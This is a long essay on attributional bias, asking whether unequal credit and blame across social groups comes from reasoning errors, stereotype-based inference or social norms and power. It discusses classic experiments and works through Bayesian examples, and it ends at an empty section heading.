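# Attributional bias: social norms, stereotypes and power, or errors of reasoning?

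## What attribution is and what the claim says

Attribution is judging what caused someone's action or its outcome. Social psychologists have studied it since the late 1950s, often by asking people to explain their own or other people's successes and failures. Attributional bias is a systematic tendency to favour some kinds of explanation over others. One claim is that members of powerful groups get personal credit when they succeed, while members of less powerful groups get personal blame when they fail. Some who make this claim also argue that the bias reflects social norms, stereotypes and power more than faulty reasoning.

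Suppose a woman and a man each win a mathematics competition with the same score on the same problems. An observer remarks that he is gifted and that she must have worked very hard, or perhaps that the problems happened to suit her. Either remark could be true, since people win competitions through talent, practice and sometimes luck, and the observer may never learn which it was here. The puzzle is why the observer explains the same result differently for the man and the woman.

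### Causes in the person, causes in the circumstances

The terms for sorting such remarks go back to the psychologist Fritz Heider, whose book *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958) founded the field. Heider proposed that ordinary people trace the result of an action to factors in the person and in the environment. In his scheme, talent and practice are internal causes, while an easy set of problems or a lucky guess is an external one.

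Later researchers took the internal/external distinction to be the book's main idea. Malle and Ickes (2000), in *Fritz Heider*, think this is a misreading. Heider probably cared more about the distinction between intentional and unintentional behaviour, and he separated two questions that his readers confused: why someone succeeded or failed, and why someone did a thing at all, which calls for motives and reasons. The dispute in the mathematics case is about credit and blame for an outcome, not about why the woman entered. For questions about outcomes, Heider himself thought that a later psychologist, Bernard Weiner, had developed the approach well.

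Weiner showed that dividing causes into "internal" and "external" is too coarse. Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, surveyed ten studies of how people explain success and found that, out of an almost unlimited number of possible causes, a few recurred, above all ability and effort. In 1971 he and his colleagues had already classified four common causes by two properties, locus and stability. Locus is whether the cause lies inside or outside the person. Stability is whether the cause lasts. For someone rowing across a lake, the lake's narrowness is a stable cause of success and a helpful wind is an unstable one. The third property, controllability, came from the observation that mood and effort are both internal and changeable, but only effort is under a person's control.

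| Cause | Locus | Stability | Can the person control it? | What an observer might say of a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | internal | stable | no | "She has a gift for this." |
| Effort | internal | unstable | yes | "She trained for months." |
| Task difficulty | external | stable | no | "It is an easy competition." |
| Luck | external | unstable | no | "Her favourite topic came up." |

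The three properties appear in how people themselves judge causes. Researchers asked people to rate or group causes, then used statistics to identify the underlying dimensions. Nearly every study that Weiner tabulated found locus, and most found the other two.

Weiner admitted that the four causes fit their categories less neatly. People who think ability can grow with learning see it as unstable. People often treat effort as a fixed trait, calling someone lazy or industrious, and they sometimes speak of luck as though it belonged to the person. Weiner came to think that aptitude, temporary exertion, objective task characteristics and chance would have been better labels. This ambiguity is a practical concern for any study that asks people to rate causes using the original four words. One observer who chooses "effort" may mean that she trained hard for this competition, while another may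 mean that she is a hard worker, and only the second explanation is much help in predicting how she will do next year.

### Why effort and ability are different kinds of credit

An internal explanation therefore doesn't by itself show whether the observer was being generous. Each of Weiner's properties has its own consequences. Locus affects pride, since students take pride in a top grade they earned but not in one the teacher gave the whole class. Stability affects expectations, because people expect a result to recur when they think its cause will last. Controllability accounts for much of praise and blame. According to Weiner (2018), onlookers tend to feel anger when they think a student failed for lack of effort, because the student could have tried harder, and sympathy when they think the student lacked aptitude.

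The evidence on praise and blame goes back to experiments that Weiner and Andy Kukla published in 1970, in which people assigned rewards and punishments for different combinations of ability, effort and outcome. Weiner (1980) recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* that the largest rewards went to people of low ability who tried hard and succeeded, and the harshest punishments to able people who did not try and failed.

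Espinoza, Arêas da Luz Fontes and Arms-Chavez (2014), in *Attributional Gender Bias*, studied how secondary school teachers explained their students' results in mathematics. For high-achieving students, the teachers at first attributed boys' successes to ability and girls' to effort. They attributed boys' failures to lack of effort and girls' to lack of ability. *Exploring the Nature of Teachers' Math-Gender Stereotypes* (2022) uses the term "girls' compensation" misconception for the belief that girls succeed in mathematics only through hard work, while successful boys are talented.

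All of these causes are internal, so a questionnaire that asked only whether the teachers pointed to the student or to the circumstances could have missed the difference entirely. It is also not obvious which student is worse off. If Weiner is right about praise and blame, the girl who wins by effort should be admired, and the boy who fails for lack of effort should face anger. But teachers would expect less of the girl in future. Ability lasts, so they would expect the boy to repeat his success and the girl to repeat her failure, and would have a reason to choose him for the next competition. This is a prediction from Weiner's scheme, not a finding about these teachers, but it explains why an observer can sincerely praise someone and still hold her back.

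### Two halves that need not go together

"Credit" and "blame" are loose words, then, and the claim needs a tighter statement. Call a group dominant if it has more power and status in a given society, and marginalised if it has less; which group is which can change with the setting. Unequal attribution, stated in terms of locus, is the conjunction of two claims:

- **The success half.** For the same success, observers give more weight to internal causes when the person belongs to a dominant group than when the person belongs to a marginalised one.
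- **The failure half.** For the same failure, observers give more weight to internal causes when the person belongs to a marginalised group than when the person belongs to a dominant one.

"The same" has to cover both the result and what the observer knows about each person. If the observer has watched the woman train for a year and has never seen the man study, then "she worked hard" reports what the observer saw.

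Either half of the claim could be true without the other. Suppose an observer splits 100 points between internal and external causes (the numbers are invented). For a win, the man gets 80 internal points and the woman 60. For a loss, he gets 40 and she gets 60. Both halves hold, but each person averages 60 internal points across wins and losses, so a study that pooled the two outcomes would report no difference. A second observer gives the woman 80 internal points and the man 60, whatever the outcome. Here the failure half holds and the success half is reversed. This observer treats women's results, good or bad, as revealing more about them than men's results reveal about men. That bias is different from denying women credit and would need a different explanation.

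The possibility remains open because studies have often tested one half of the claim at a time and have not always found what it predicts. In *Ability or Luck*, Hamilton and Lordan (2023) reviewed experiments on whether observers credit other people's success to luck or to ability, which is only the success half. They found fairly consistent support where the groups differed by race and much less where they differed by gender. In an account published by the University of Texas at San Antonio (UTSA), researchers even reported the reverse from an experiment with teachers. The teachers were more likely to attribute the success of girls and of Black and Hispanic students to ability and effort, and the success of boys and of white and Asian students to outside factors such as parental involvement.

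That last example shows another weakness in the definition, because parents are external to a student but not to the student's ethnic group. *A Systematic Review of Teachers' Causal Attributions* (2018) includes Canadian research in which teachers gave more emphasis to family background and socio-economic status when judging Aboriginal students than when judging others. Weiner's scheme treats these as external causes, which take some of the blame off the child. But a teacher who cites a child's family may be shifting the blame to the child's ethnic group. A test based on locus will count such an answer as lenient, whatever the teacher meant by it.

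### Where the wording comes from

*Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models explain outcomes differently for people from different groups. It describes attributional bias as a reflection of social norms, stereotypes and power structures, and "not merely" of errors of reasoning, citing a 2017 article by Jessica Robinson in the journal *Communication Teacher*.

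Robinson's article is weak support for the claim. Its abstract describes a classroom activity for communication courses that aims to teach students to define attribution theory and attribution bias, give examples of explanations by personality and by situation, and recognise when and why people use each. The abstract reports no data and does not mention social groups or power. The idea could still be true. It has a long history in social psychology, and checking it means reconstructing the argument from that older research.

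Someone who says attributional bias is "not merely errors" can agree that the observer of the two winners reasoned badly, and add that something social was also at work. Evidence that norms, stereotypes or power shift people's explanations would be enough to support this claim. The claim that bias is social "rather than errors" denies the bad reasoning and is much harder to establish. It needs the same evidence, plus a demonstration that the observer concluded what a sound reasoner would have concluded from the same beliefs and information. The popular version, "more than faulty reasoning", is an awkward middle position. It implies that the more social causes explain, the less bad reasoning does, but this may be wrong, since a stereotype could be what causes the bad reasoning.

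The wording raises two questions that writers on the subject often conflate, a causal one about what makes observers explain the two wins differently and an evaluative one about whether either explanation is mistaken. Heider saw that a psychologist could pursue the causal question by itself. He wrote that because common-sense psychology guides how people treat one another, researchers have to deal with it "regardless of whether its assumptions and principles prove valid". Reisenzein and Rudolph quote this line at the start of their account of the field in *The Discovery of Common-Sense Psychology*.

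The evaluative question needs a standard of correctness, which is often missing. In the mathematics case nobody has established why the woman won, so nobody can say whether the observer's answer is right. Raj and colleagues concede that their own tests have the same limit, since they can show that a model treats groups differently but not which of its explanations is correct. Hamilton and Lordan are less careful. They suggest in their introduction that observers put a woman's success down to luck because they did not expect her to succeed. That explains the habit causally, but they also judge it by calling it an "attribution error". Observers with low expectations may well be making an error, but their low expectations alone do not show that they are.

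There are four competing explanations of unequal attribution. The first is that observers make reasoning errors, either by attributing too much to people and too little to their situations (the correspondence bias) or by explaining results in ways that flatter their own group. Only this explanation treats the attributions as mistaken by definition. The second is that observers reason normally from stereotype expectations, which are prior beliefs about how likely a group's members are to do well, so an unexpected success looks like luck or unusual effort. The third is that social norms bring approval to people who give certain kinds of explanation and make one group the default, so that only the other group's results seem to need explaining. The fourth is that the pattern follows differences in power and helps to preserve them, because it makes people at both the top and the bottom seem to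 have earned their positions.

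## The view that the pattern is a reasoning error

The case for error starts with an experiment in *The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967). Jones and Harris gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay on Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's exam answer, and asked them to estimate the writer's true opinion. Some essays defended Castro and some criticised him. They told some students that the writer had picked a side freely, and others that the exam question had dictated it.

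The students inferred a good deal about what writers believed from essays on a dictated side, though such essays would seem to reveal nothing about their writers' beliefs. On a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him), they placed the writers of dictated pro-Castro essays at 44 on average and the writers of dictated anti-Castro essays at 23. When the writers had chosen the side, the averages were 60 and 17.

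Jones and Harris wondered whether some students had missed or disbelieved the story about the exam. For a second experiment, they turned the essay into the opening of a college debate, where people often argue for views they do not hold. Some participants first had to write for an assigned side themselves, which made no systematic difference. A third experiment used recorded speeches about racial segregation, and the speaker had a list of ready-made arguments to draw on. Each time, knowing that someone else had assigned the side removed only about half of the gap between the two kinds of writer.

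| Topic | Gap in inferred opinion, side chosen | Gap in inferred opinion, side assigned | Share of the gap that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castro, exam answer | 42 | 21 | 50% |
| Castro, debate | 35 | 18 | 51% |
| Segregation, Northern speaker | 52 | 30 | 57% |
| Segregation, Southern speaker | 52 | 25 | 49% |

(The Castro scale ran from 10 to 70 and the segregation scale from 15 to 105.)

Jones and Harris concluded that observers do allow for constraints, but less than "a rational analysis" would suggest. They had some doubts about this, because writers who were assigned a side still selected and arranged their own arguments, and a reader might reasonably look for sincerity in those choices. They expected the effect to vanish if the writer had merely read out somebody else's text. The averages also don't show how much the students disagreed. Their opinions varied far more about writers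 assigned the pro-Castro side than about any other writers, because some students took the essay close to face value and others ignored it almost completely.

### Why people might underrate situations

The Stanford psychologist Lee Ross named this tendency the fundamental attribution error in 1977. Gilbert and Malone (1995) recount in *The Correspondence Bias* that Ross thought people hold a mistaken theory of behaviour and take strong situations for weak ones. For example, they imagine that a debate coach's order is easy to resist, so they treat a debater who obeys it as if he had spoken more or less freely.

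Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz illustrated the idea with a mock quiz show. They arbitrarily assigned people to be quizmasters or contestants, and had the quizmasters write questions from their own obscure knowledge. The contestants missed many of the answers. Observers concluded that the quizmasters were brighter, although almost anyone looks well informed when choosing the questions. In an obituary from Stanford, Ross describes the answerer in such an exchange as "the person who has less power", so power has always been part of the error view. With Craig Anderson, Ross wrote in *Shortcomings in the attribution process* that ordinary people's systematic errors have serious consequences for the society they build.

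People sometimes overlook a constraint they understand well, so a mistaken theory of behaviour can't be the whole explanation. Daniel Gilbert, Brett Pelham and Douglas Krull proposed in 1988 that attribution has two steps. The observer first infers a trait from the behaviour, which takes little effort, and then corrects the inference for the situation, which takes attention. A busy observer completes the first step but corrects too little.

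To test this, they showed people a silent video of a woman who looked nervous while talking to a stranger. Subtitles gave the topics of conversation, which were mundane for some viewers, such as hobbies, and embarrassing for others, such as sexual fantasies. Viewers with no other task judged her a less anxious person when the topics were embarrassing. Viewers who had to rehearse strings of words during the video judged her equally anxious either way. They might have been too busy to read the subtitles, so in another version the words to rehearse were the topics themselves. These viewers memorised the topics but still did not take them into account when judging how anxious she was.

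This is better evidence of bad reasoning than the quiz show. Gilbert and Malone distinguish four ways in which observers arrive at an unwarranted trait:

- They don't notice the situation, or don't see it as the person in it does.
- They notice it but misjudge how people usually act in it.
- They expect a certain behaviour and therefore see more of it than there was.
- They infer a trait and don't finish correcting for the situation.

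Gilbert and Malone call all of these errors because they use the word for any departure from a rational baseline, whatever its cause. If an error means reasoning unsoundly from one's own beliefs and evidence, only the unfinished correction is clearly one. Someone who doesn't know about a constraint, or misjudges its strength, can reason soundly and still reach a false conclusion. Gilbert and Malone classify the quiz show as a failure to notice the situation, but the viewers who had memorised the topics can't claim ignorance in the same way.

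Gilbert and Malone point out that social psychologists deliberately build experiments around situations whose power people will underestimate, because those are the interesting ones. Such experiments can clearly show that the error happens, but they are a poor guide to how common it is outside the laboratory.

### From individuals to groups

The findings so far don't concern groups, since the nervous woman's viewers would presumably have misjudged a nervous man too. Thomas Pettigrew connected the error to groups in 1979 with what he called the "ultimate attribution error". He proposed that prejudiced people attribute a bad act to character more when an outsider does it than when one of their own does, and that they explain away an outsider's good acts.

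Pettigrew listed four ways of doing this, which differ in the locus of the cause and in whether anyone could have controlled it. The remarks in the table show how a prejudiced man might use each one to explain the woman's win in the mathematics competition.

| Explanation of the good act | Locus | Controllable? | What the observer might say |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is an exceptional case | internal | no | "She isn't like other women." |
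| She had luck or a special advantage | external | no | "The judges wanted a woman to win." |
| She was highly motivated | internal | yes | "She was desperate to prove a point." |
| The situation produced it | external | yes | "Her teacher drilled her on these problems." |

Two of the four explanations are internal. An observer who calls the woman exceptional gives her full credit for her talent but keeps a low opinion of women's talent in general, because she no longer counts as a typical woman. A test that compares internal with external explanations would count this one as generous to her, so a null result on that test doesn't rule out Pettigrew's theory.

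Pettigrew had only three earlier studies to build on. In one of them, by Birt Duncan, white participants judged an ambiguous shove to be more violent when a black person did the shoving. By 1990 Miles Hewstone could review 19 studies, and he found support for three parts of the theory. People gave more internal explanations for good acts, and fewer for bad ones, when the person belonged to their own group. They attributed outsiders' failures to lack of ability more often, and explained away outsiders' successes. When they had to explain a difference between groups, they preferred explanations that flattered their own group.

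Hewstone nevertheless judged the overall support to be limited. Pettigrew's detailed scheme was less well supported than the broad idea that people favour their own side. *Attributional Bias and Identity in a Conflict Region* (Hunter and Stringer, 1999) reports that Hewstone also found that the bias usually appeared on only some of a study's measures, and that it was not the universal phenomenon earlier writers had predicted. If the bias were an error built into how people reason about outsiders, it ought to appear more regularly.

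A related generalisation, the actor–observer difference, fared worse. Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett suggested in the early 1970s that people explain their own behaviour by the situation and other people's by traits, and textbooks repeated this for decades. In 2006 Bertram Malle pooled 173 studies and found an average effect close to zero. The expected difference appeared for bad events but reversed for good ones, which people attributed to internal causes more often when explaining their own behaviour than when explaining other people's. Malle's result counts against the idea that observers are simply blind to situations, because people in these studies cited circumstances when explaining bad events of their own. It does not settle whether the Castro readers made an error, since they were all judging other people.

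Malle's result and Hewstone's both fit favouritism better than a mental shortcut. The two-step account requires a busy observer but no motive. Own-group favouritism seems to require a wish to think well of oneself and one's group, or at least a habit of giving insiders the benefit of the doubt. Both count as errors when they lead to explanations the evidence doesn't support, but they call for different remedies. More time to think should help a busy observer, but a motivated one might use it to justify the same explanation.

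### Did the Castro readers make a mistake?

To say that the Castro readers reasoned badly, one needs a standard of good reasoning. The usual standard is the discounting principle, that behaviour should not be attributed to a trait when the situation already explains it. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, object that psychologists have applied this principle as if situations guaranteed behaviour. A power cut does guarantee that a light bulb stays dark, so the dark bulb is no evidence that it is broken. An instruction to write an essay is different because some people refuse. When Steven Sherman instructed students in 1980 to write in support of a controversial school policy, only about two-thirds complied. It is therefore correct to infer that a student who obeys such an instruction is a little less likely to be a fierce opponent of the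 policy than a student picked at random.

Michael Morris and Richard Larrick had worked out this argument in 1995. They showed mathematically that an observer should discount the trait completely when the situation alone was enough to produce the act, and only partly when it wasn't. They then repeated the Castro study, but also asked participants how likely various events were, such as an opponent of Castro writing a favourable essay when instructed to. On average, participants expected about 85% compliance with the instructions. Given what they believed about the instructions, their conclusions about the writer were roughly correct according to probability theory.

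Walker and colleagues extended the argument to traits and situations that vary by degree. Their example is a visitor to a museum with a donation jar, where a docent (a museum guide) may or may not be watching. Let *a* be the probability that the visitor donates, *d* the strength of the visitor's generosity and *s* the strength of the situation. The model is

log(*a* / (1 − *a*)) = *s* + *d*

The left-hand side is the log odds of donating, which is the logarithm of the chance that the visitor donates divided by the chance that she doesn't. Zero means an even chance. Positive contributions from the person or the situation make donating more likely, negative ones make it less likely, and the contributions add up.

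Suppose that 73% of visitors donate when nobody is watching. Then *s* is 0, and *d* for the average visitor is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. If 92% donate when the docent is watching, the log odds rise to about 2.4, so the docent contributes about 1.4, which Walker and colleagues round to 1.5. The docent has a considerable influence, but 8% of visitors still don't donate.

The observer has to reason in the other direction, from the donation to the visitor's character. In an invented example, half of the visitors are generous (*d* = 1) and half are stingy (*d* = −1). Without the docent, 73% of the generous and 27% of the stingy donate, so an observer who sees a donation should be 73% confident that the donor is generous. With the docent watching, the donation rates rise to about 92% and 62%, and the observer's confidence should fall to 60%. It should return to 50%, its level before the donation,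 only if the situation is so strong that practically everyone donates.

Walker and colleagues applied the model to the original Castro experiment, assuming that 88% of people with no opinion either way would write on the side they were assigned. The model produced the same pattern as the students' answers, with a large gap between pro-Castro and anti-Castro writers who chose their side and a smaller gap between those who did not. The smaller gap would nearly disappear only if they assumed that more than 98% would comply. They did not try to fit the exact numbers, which would have required guessing how students used the scale in 1967.

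The model also accounts for a finding that is hard to reconcile with Ross's claim that people habitually underrate situations. In a study reported in 1982, George Quattrone told readers that an essay's author already agreed with its position on legalising marijuana, then asked how much pressure the experimental situation had exerted. Readers inferred pressure towards that position, although the author's own opinion could have explained the essay. The log-odds model treats this as the Castro result with the roles of opinion and situation exchanged. If an opinion makes an essay more likely without making it certain, the essay is still some evidence of pressure. Krull similarly found in 1993 that distracted observers who were trying to learn about the situation rather than the person jumped to a conclusion about the situation and failed to correct it for the person's traits.

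Walker and colleagues acknowledge that another explanation also fits the answers. Readers might have made two mistakes, believing that the assignment left the writer no choice and then failing to discount for it. Walker and colleagues reject this explanation as needlessly complicated. The estimates that Morris and Larrick collected are a better reason to doubt it, since participants who expected 85% compliance evidently thought a writer could refuse.

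A harder problem is that people can reason soundly from a false belief. In Sherman's research, nearly three-quarters of the students who were asked only to predict their own behaviour said they would refuse to write the essay. Far fewer students actually refused, which is the misjudgement Ross had in mind. But the 85% compliance that Morris and Larrick's participants expected is higher than the rate Sherman observed. The topics and questions were different, so neither figure shows whether people generally underrate the effect of instructions. Walker and colleagues accept that people may misjudge particular constraints, but argue that this is a mistake about those situations, not a flaw in how people reason about causes.

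They also leave out the quiz show and the distraction experiments. The second omission is more serious, because viewers who memorised an embarrassing topic and then made no allowance for it were not weighing probabilities well. The error view is therefore left with a narrower claim than the one that made it famous. People who are busy, or who don't bother to think further, do neglect situations they know about, but the attentive readers of Jones and Harris's essays may have reasoned correctly.

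### Whether more thought makes judgements equal

If unequal attribution comes from unfinished correction, people who think harder about causes should treat the two groups more alike. Keck and Babcock (2018), in *Who gets the benefit of the doubt?*, ran three experiments that bear on this prediction. Participants judged a male or female employee who had turned down a colleague's request for help for unclear reasons. Keck and Babcock chose this behaviour because it goes against a stereotype of women as helpful. They led some participants to reason more carefully about why the employee had refused, either by asking them to or by drawing attention to the uncertainty.

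Half of the prediction came true. Without the prompt, participants mostly explained the refusal by the employee's character, whether the employee was a man or a woman. With the prompt, they thought more carefully and gave more weight to circumstances, which fits the two-step account. But they did so more for the woman than for the man, and as a result they judged her more favourably than a man who had refused in the same way.

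This case involved refusing a favour rather than failing a test, and the stereotype was flattering. With an unflattering stereotype, the same process could work against the woman. Participants who believed that women are weak at mathematics and thought hard about why one had won a competition might attribute her win to luck or an unusually helpful teacher. The two-step account describes when observers look for a cause in the situation, but not which cause they will find. Keck and Babcock's participants evidently drew on their stereotype expectations.

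### Why would the error favour one group?

A general error applies to everyone, so it can't by itself produce a difference between groups. The invented observer described earlier gives the man 80 internal points for winning and 40 for losing, and the woman 60 for either. If a correspondence bias adds 10 points to every judgement, the man gets 90 for winning and 50 for losing, and the woman gets 70 for either. Both receive too much credit and too much blame, but the difference between them is still 20 points in each case, so the correspondence bias didn't create it.

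A defender of the error view could reply that an error made equally about everyone can still harm some people more than others when their situations differ. In the quiz show, observers who ignored the rules for both roles were unfair to the contestants and too generous to the quizmasters. Gustav Ichheiser made the political version of this point in 1949, in a passage that Gilbert and Malone quote. He thought such "social blindness" kept privileged people from understanding those who lived in "an invisible jail". If one student has a private tutor and another works every evening, an observer who overlooks both facts will give the first too much credit for succeeding and the second too much blame for failing.

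This is probably the best argument for treating a general error as a source of social injustice, but it doesn't describe unequal attribution. The observer explains both students' results in the same way and is wrong because their circumstances differed. The observer knows of no difference in circumstances between the two winners of the mathematics competition, yet explains their wins differently. An experiment that changes only a name or a gender holds the circumstances fixed, so ignoring circumstances equally for everyone can't explain any difference it finds.

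Own-group favouritism comes closer, because it does treat groups differently. But it predicts that men will find excuses for men and women for women, so it would disadvantage the less powerful group only where the more powerful one does most of the judging, as it may in hiring or promotion. Groups also differ in how much they favour themselves. Among the Northern Irish schoolboys whom Hunter and Stringer studied, Catholics, the group with lower status, explained good and bad acts in ways that favoured their own side over the other, and Protestants did not. A mental habit common to everyone would not predict that difference, or explain why Keck and Babcock's participants, once they had started looking for excuses, looked harder on the woman's behalf.

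## The view that stereotypes work through ordinary inference

If a flattering stereotype led Keck and Babcock's participants to look harder for ways to excuse the woman, expectations might explain unequal attribution without any special flaw in reasoning. According to the expectation account, people attribute expected results to stable causes and unexpected results to unstable ones, such as luck or unusual effort. Someone whose reliable car won't start one morning blames the cold, while someone whose car breaks down every month blames the car. Observers who think one group is better at something than another will explain people's results in much the same way.

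An observer who expects men to be good at mathematics will attribute a man's success to ability and his failure to bad luck or a lack of effort. If the same observer expects little of women, they will attribute a woman's failure to a lack of ability and her success to luck or extra work. In Weiner's terms, the view predicts whether the observer chooses a stable or an unstable cause (stability), not whether the cause is internal or external (locus). This fits the finding about teachers who attributed boys' good results in mathematics to ability and girls' to effort.

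### The first test

Kay Deaux and Tim Emswiller published a test of this idea in 1974. They had people judge either a man or a woman, who did equally well at picking out hidden objects. The objects were mechanical tools for some participants and household utensils for others, which made the task seem masculine or feminine. Participants rated the performance on a scale from luck to ability. On the masculine task, they rated the man's performance closer to the ability end than the woman's. Deaux (1983), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled predicting this result from people's different expectations of men and women.

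The feminine task should have produced the opposite result, with the man's success put down to luck, but participants explained his success and the woman's alike. Deaux's explanation was that they thought the feminine task was easier, although they had no reason to think so. Success at an easy task surprises nobody and reveals little about ability. This explanation saves the account, but only by using participants' low opinion of women's tasks to explain part of what their low expectations of women were supposed to explain.

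The scale is another weakness, because a rating closer to luck is automatically further from ability. Swim and Sanna (1996), in *He's skilled, she's lucky*, pooled later studies and found most support for the role of expectations on masculine tasks, though the size of most differences depended on measures that were not independent of one another. The luck finding has also appeared in research that did not involve tools or utensils. Disher, Guerra and Haeffel (2021), in *Men have ability, women are lucky*, asked 420 American adults about men and women who knew something, did not know it, or held a justified belief that was true only by accident. Participants credited the men and women with similar knowledge and thought them equally likely to have the right answer, but were more inclined to attribute the women's knowledge to luck.

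### The same rule with different starting beliefs

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how sound reasoning could produce both halves of unequal attribution. For a competitor who succeeds, it gives

P(skilled | success) = P(success | skilled) × P(skilled) / P(success)

P(skilled) is the prior, the observer's belief before seeing the result. The left-hand side is the belief afterwards.

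Suppose that skilled people succeed 90% of the time and unskilled people 30% of the time, and that an observer believes 70% of group A and 40% of group B are skilled. These numbers, and those in the calculations on skill below, are invented. Among 100 competitors from group A, the observer expects 63 skilled winners and 9 unskilled ones, so a winner from group A is skilled with probability 63/72, or 0.875. Among 100 from group B, the observer expects 36 skilled winners and 18 unskilled ones, so the probability is 36/54, or 0.667.

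The difference is reversed for failures. The observer expects 28 losers from group A, of whom 21 are unskilled, and 46 from group B, of whom 42 are unskilled. The probability that a loser lacks skill is 0.75 in group A and 0.913 in group B. The observer applies the same rule to everyone, but is more likely to see ability in a winner from group A and a lack of ability in a loser from group B.

The observer's opinion of the winner from group B also rises more, by 27 points compared with about 18 for the winner from group A. The observer may be sincerely impressed by her and still rate her lower than the winner from group A.

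A winner can be skilled without skill having caused the win. Skilled people win 90% of the time and unskilled people 30%, so a third of skilled people's wins would have happened without the skill, assuming that skill never hurts. The probability that skill made the difference is therefore two-thirds of the figures above, about 0.58 for the winner from group A and 0.44 for the winner from group B, a smaller gap that still favors group A.

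### Obstacles make success more impressive

The observer assumed that skilled people had the same chance of success in both groups. Suppose instead that 70% of people in each group are skilled, but that group B faces obstacles which cut its success rates to 70% for the skilled and 10% for the unskilled. For an observer who knows this, both halves of unequal attribution reverse. The observer should be 0.942 confident that someone from group B who succeeds is skilled, which is higher than for group A, and only 0.5625 confident that someone from group B who fails lacks skill, which is lower than for group A.

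| What the observer believes | Skilled, before the result | Skilled, after a success | Unskilled, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Group B, fewer skilled | 0.40 | 0.667 | 0.913 |
| Group B, equally skilled but facing obstacles | 0.70 | 0.942 | 0.5625 |
| Group B, fewer skilled and facing obstacles | 0.40 | 0.824 | 0.818 |

The social psychologist Harold Kelley called this the augmentation principle. Rosenfield and Stephan explain it by separating facilitative causes, which help produce a result, from inhibitory causes, which work against it. The stronger the inhibitory cause, the more an observer should emphasise whatever overcame it. The counterpart of augmentation is discounting, where a helpful circumstance reduces the credit due to the person. If the observer thought group B had received special help that raised its success rates to 95% and 60%,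 a success would justify only 0.79 confidence in the winner's skill, even with the prior at 0.70.

Augmentation occurs only when an obstacle reduces unskilled people's chances of success by a larger proportion than skilled people's. The obstacle in the example does this, so skilled people become seven times as likely to succeed as unskilled people, up from three times. An obstacle that halved everyone's chances, to 45% for skilled people and 15% for unskilled people, would leave the ratio at three. A success would then be no better evidence of skill than before, although a failure would be weaker evidence against it.

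People sometimes reason this way. In *Perceptions of women and men as entrepreneurs*, Baron, Markman and Hirsa (2001) showed raters photographs of men and women, described to some raters as entrepreneurs and to others as managers. They expected women to benefit more from being described as entrepreneurs, since women presumably face greater obstacles to becoming one. In three studies, raters gave women, but not men, significantly higher scores as entrepreneurs than as managers. However, *Augmentation, Single Causation, Discounting, and Minimum Causation in Attributions* reports that earlier experiments on augmentation and discounting had given inconsistent results. It also reports that people were more certain of a cause when it had overcome an obstacle than when it had acted alone.

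Observers probably allow for an obstacle only when it is quite visible. Fischhoff and Shaklee (1977), in *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, found that telling people about a second possible cause did not change how likely they thought the first was to have played a part. People revised that estimate only when they learned that the second cause had definitely contributed. The experiment concerned discounting, but if augmentation works similarly, observers who know that women in general face prejudice may still make little allowance for it when judging a particular woman.

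An observer who doesn't know about the obstacles will use group A's success rates for everyone. With equal priors, this observer judges both groups identically, at 0.875 after a success and 0.75 after a failure. These judgements give group B's winners too little credit and its losers too much blame, even though they look fair. The observer applied Bayes' rule correctly but used the wrong success rates for group B. In the earlier case, with priors of 0.70 and 0.40, any mistake lay in the belief about how many members of group B were skilled.

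### Credit for a shared success

The calculations assume that everyone knows who produced the result. In most workplaces people succeed together, and observers have to guess who did what. Heilman and Haynes, in *No Credit Where Credit Is Due* (2005), studied these guesses in three experiments with students at New York University. The students read about a man and a woman who had worked together on a financial task, chosen because people associate finance with men. Every team had an excellent score of 92 out of 100.

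In the first experiment, 60 students read a sheet of favourable ratings for an investment portfolio and then evaluated either the man or the woman. The sheets differed only in whether the heading presented the ratings as an assessment of the individual or of the group. When the praise was for the group, students rated the woman as less competent and influential than the man, and less likely to have led. When it was for the individual, they rated the two about equally competent.

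The second experiment varied how much the partners depended on each other. The team prepared a budget for a software company opening in New York and California, which meant accounting for both states' tax laws. Some of the 61 students read that each partner had studied one state's laws, so neither could have done the job alone. Others read that both partners had studied both states' laws, and the rest read only that the partners had studied tax laws.

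In the third, 90 students saw a form from the employee's supervisor. One version placed the employee in the top 2% of the people the supervisor had managed. Another placed the employee in the top 25%, the highest category on that form. The last version contained no evaluation.

| What the students knew | Man's competence (out of 9) | Woman's competence (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for the individual | 8.13 | 8.22 |
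| Praise for the group | 7.29 | 5.64 |
| Each partner had studied one state | 7.07 | 7.40 |
| Both partners had studied both states | 8.13 | 6.68 |
| Partners had "studied tax laws" | 7.63 | 6.15 |
| Past work in the top 2% | 8.36 | 8.31 |
| Past work in the top 25% | 8.07 | 7.12 |
| Nothing about past work | 8.07 | 6.80 |

The students rated the woman well below the man whenever they could credit the success to him. When they were not told who had studied what, they judged her much as they did when he could have succeeded without her. Heilman and Haynes found no difference between male and female students in any of the experiments. This counts against own-group favouritism as the explanation, since that should have led the female students to favour the woman.

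Ordinary inference can produce much of this pattern. Suppose a man and a woman work as a team that succeeds whenever at least one of them is skilled, and an observer starts with a 0.7 probability that the man is skilled and 0.4 that the woman is. The observer then expects 82% of such teams to succeed. After a success, the man's probability rises to 0.85 but the woman's rises only to 0.49, because his skill already explains the result. This is discounting, except that the other possible cause is a colleague rather than a helpful circumstance. If the task needed two skilled people, the observer would conclude from a success that both were skilled, and the gap would disappear.

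The man's ratings in the second experiment fit the calculation less well. His rating should also have been higher when the team needed both partners, but the students rated him at 7.07, compared with 8.13 when either partner could have done the work alone. The difference was not statistically significant, so it may be noise.

Heilman and Haynes think the students were rationalising rather than weighing probabilities. In what they call attributional rationalisation, people preserve their low expectations of women by crediting somebody else for a woman's success, and ambiguity allows them to distort what they see. The observer in the calculation should end up with a slightly better opinion of the woman, and of women in finance generally, whereas people who rationalise would keep their old opinion. The experiments measured students' opinions of the employees but not whether their expectations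 of women had changed, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Do people revise their expectations?

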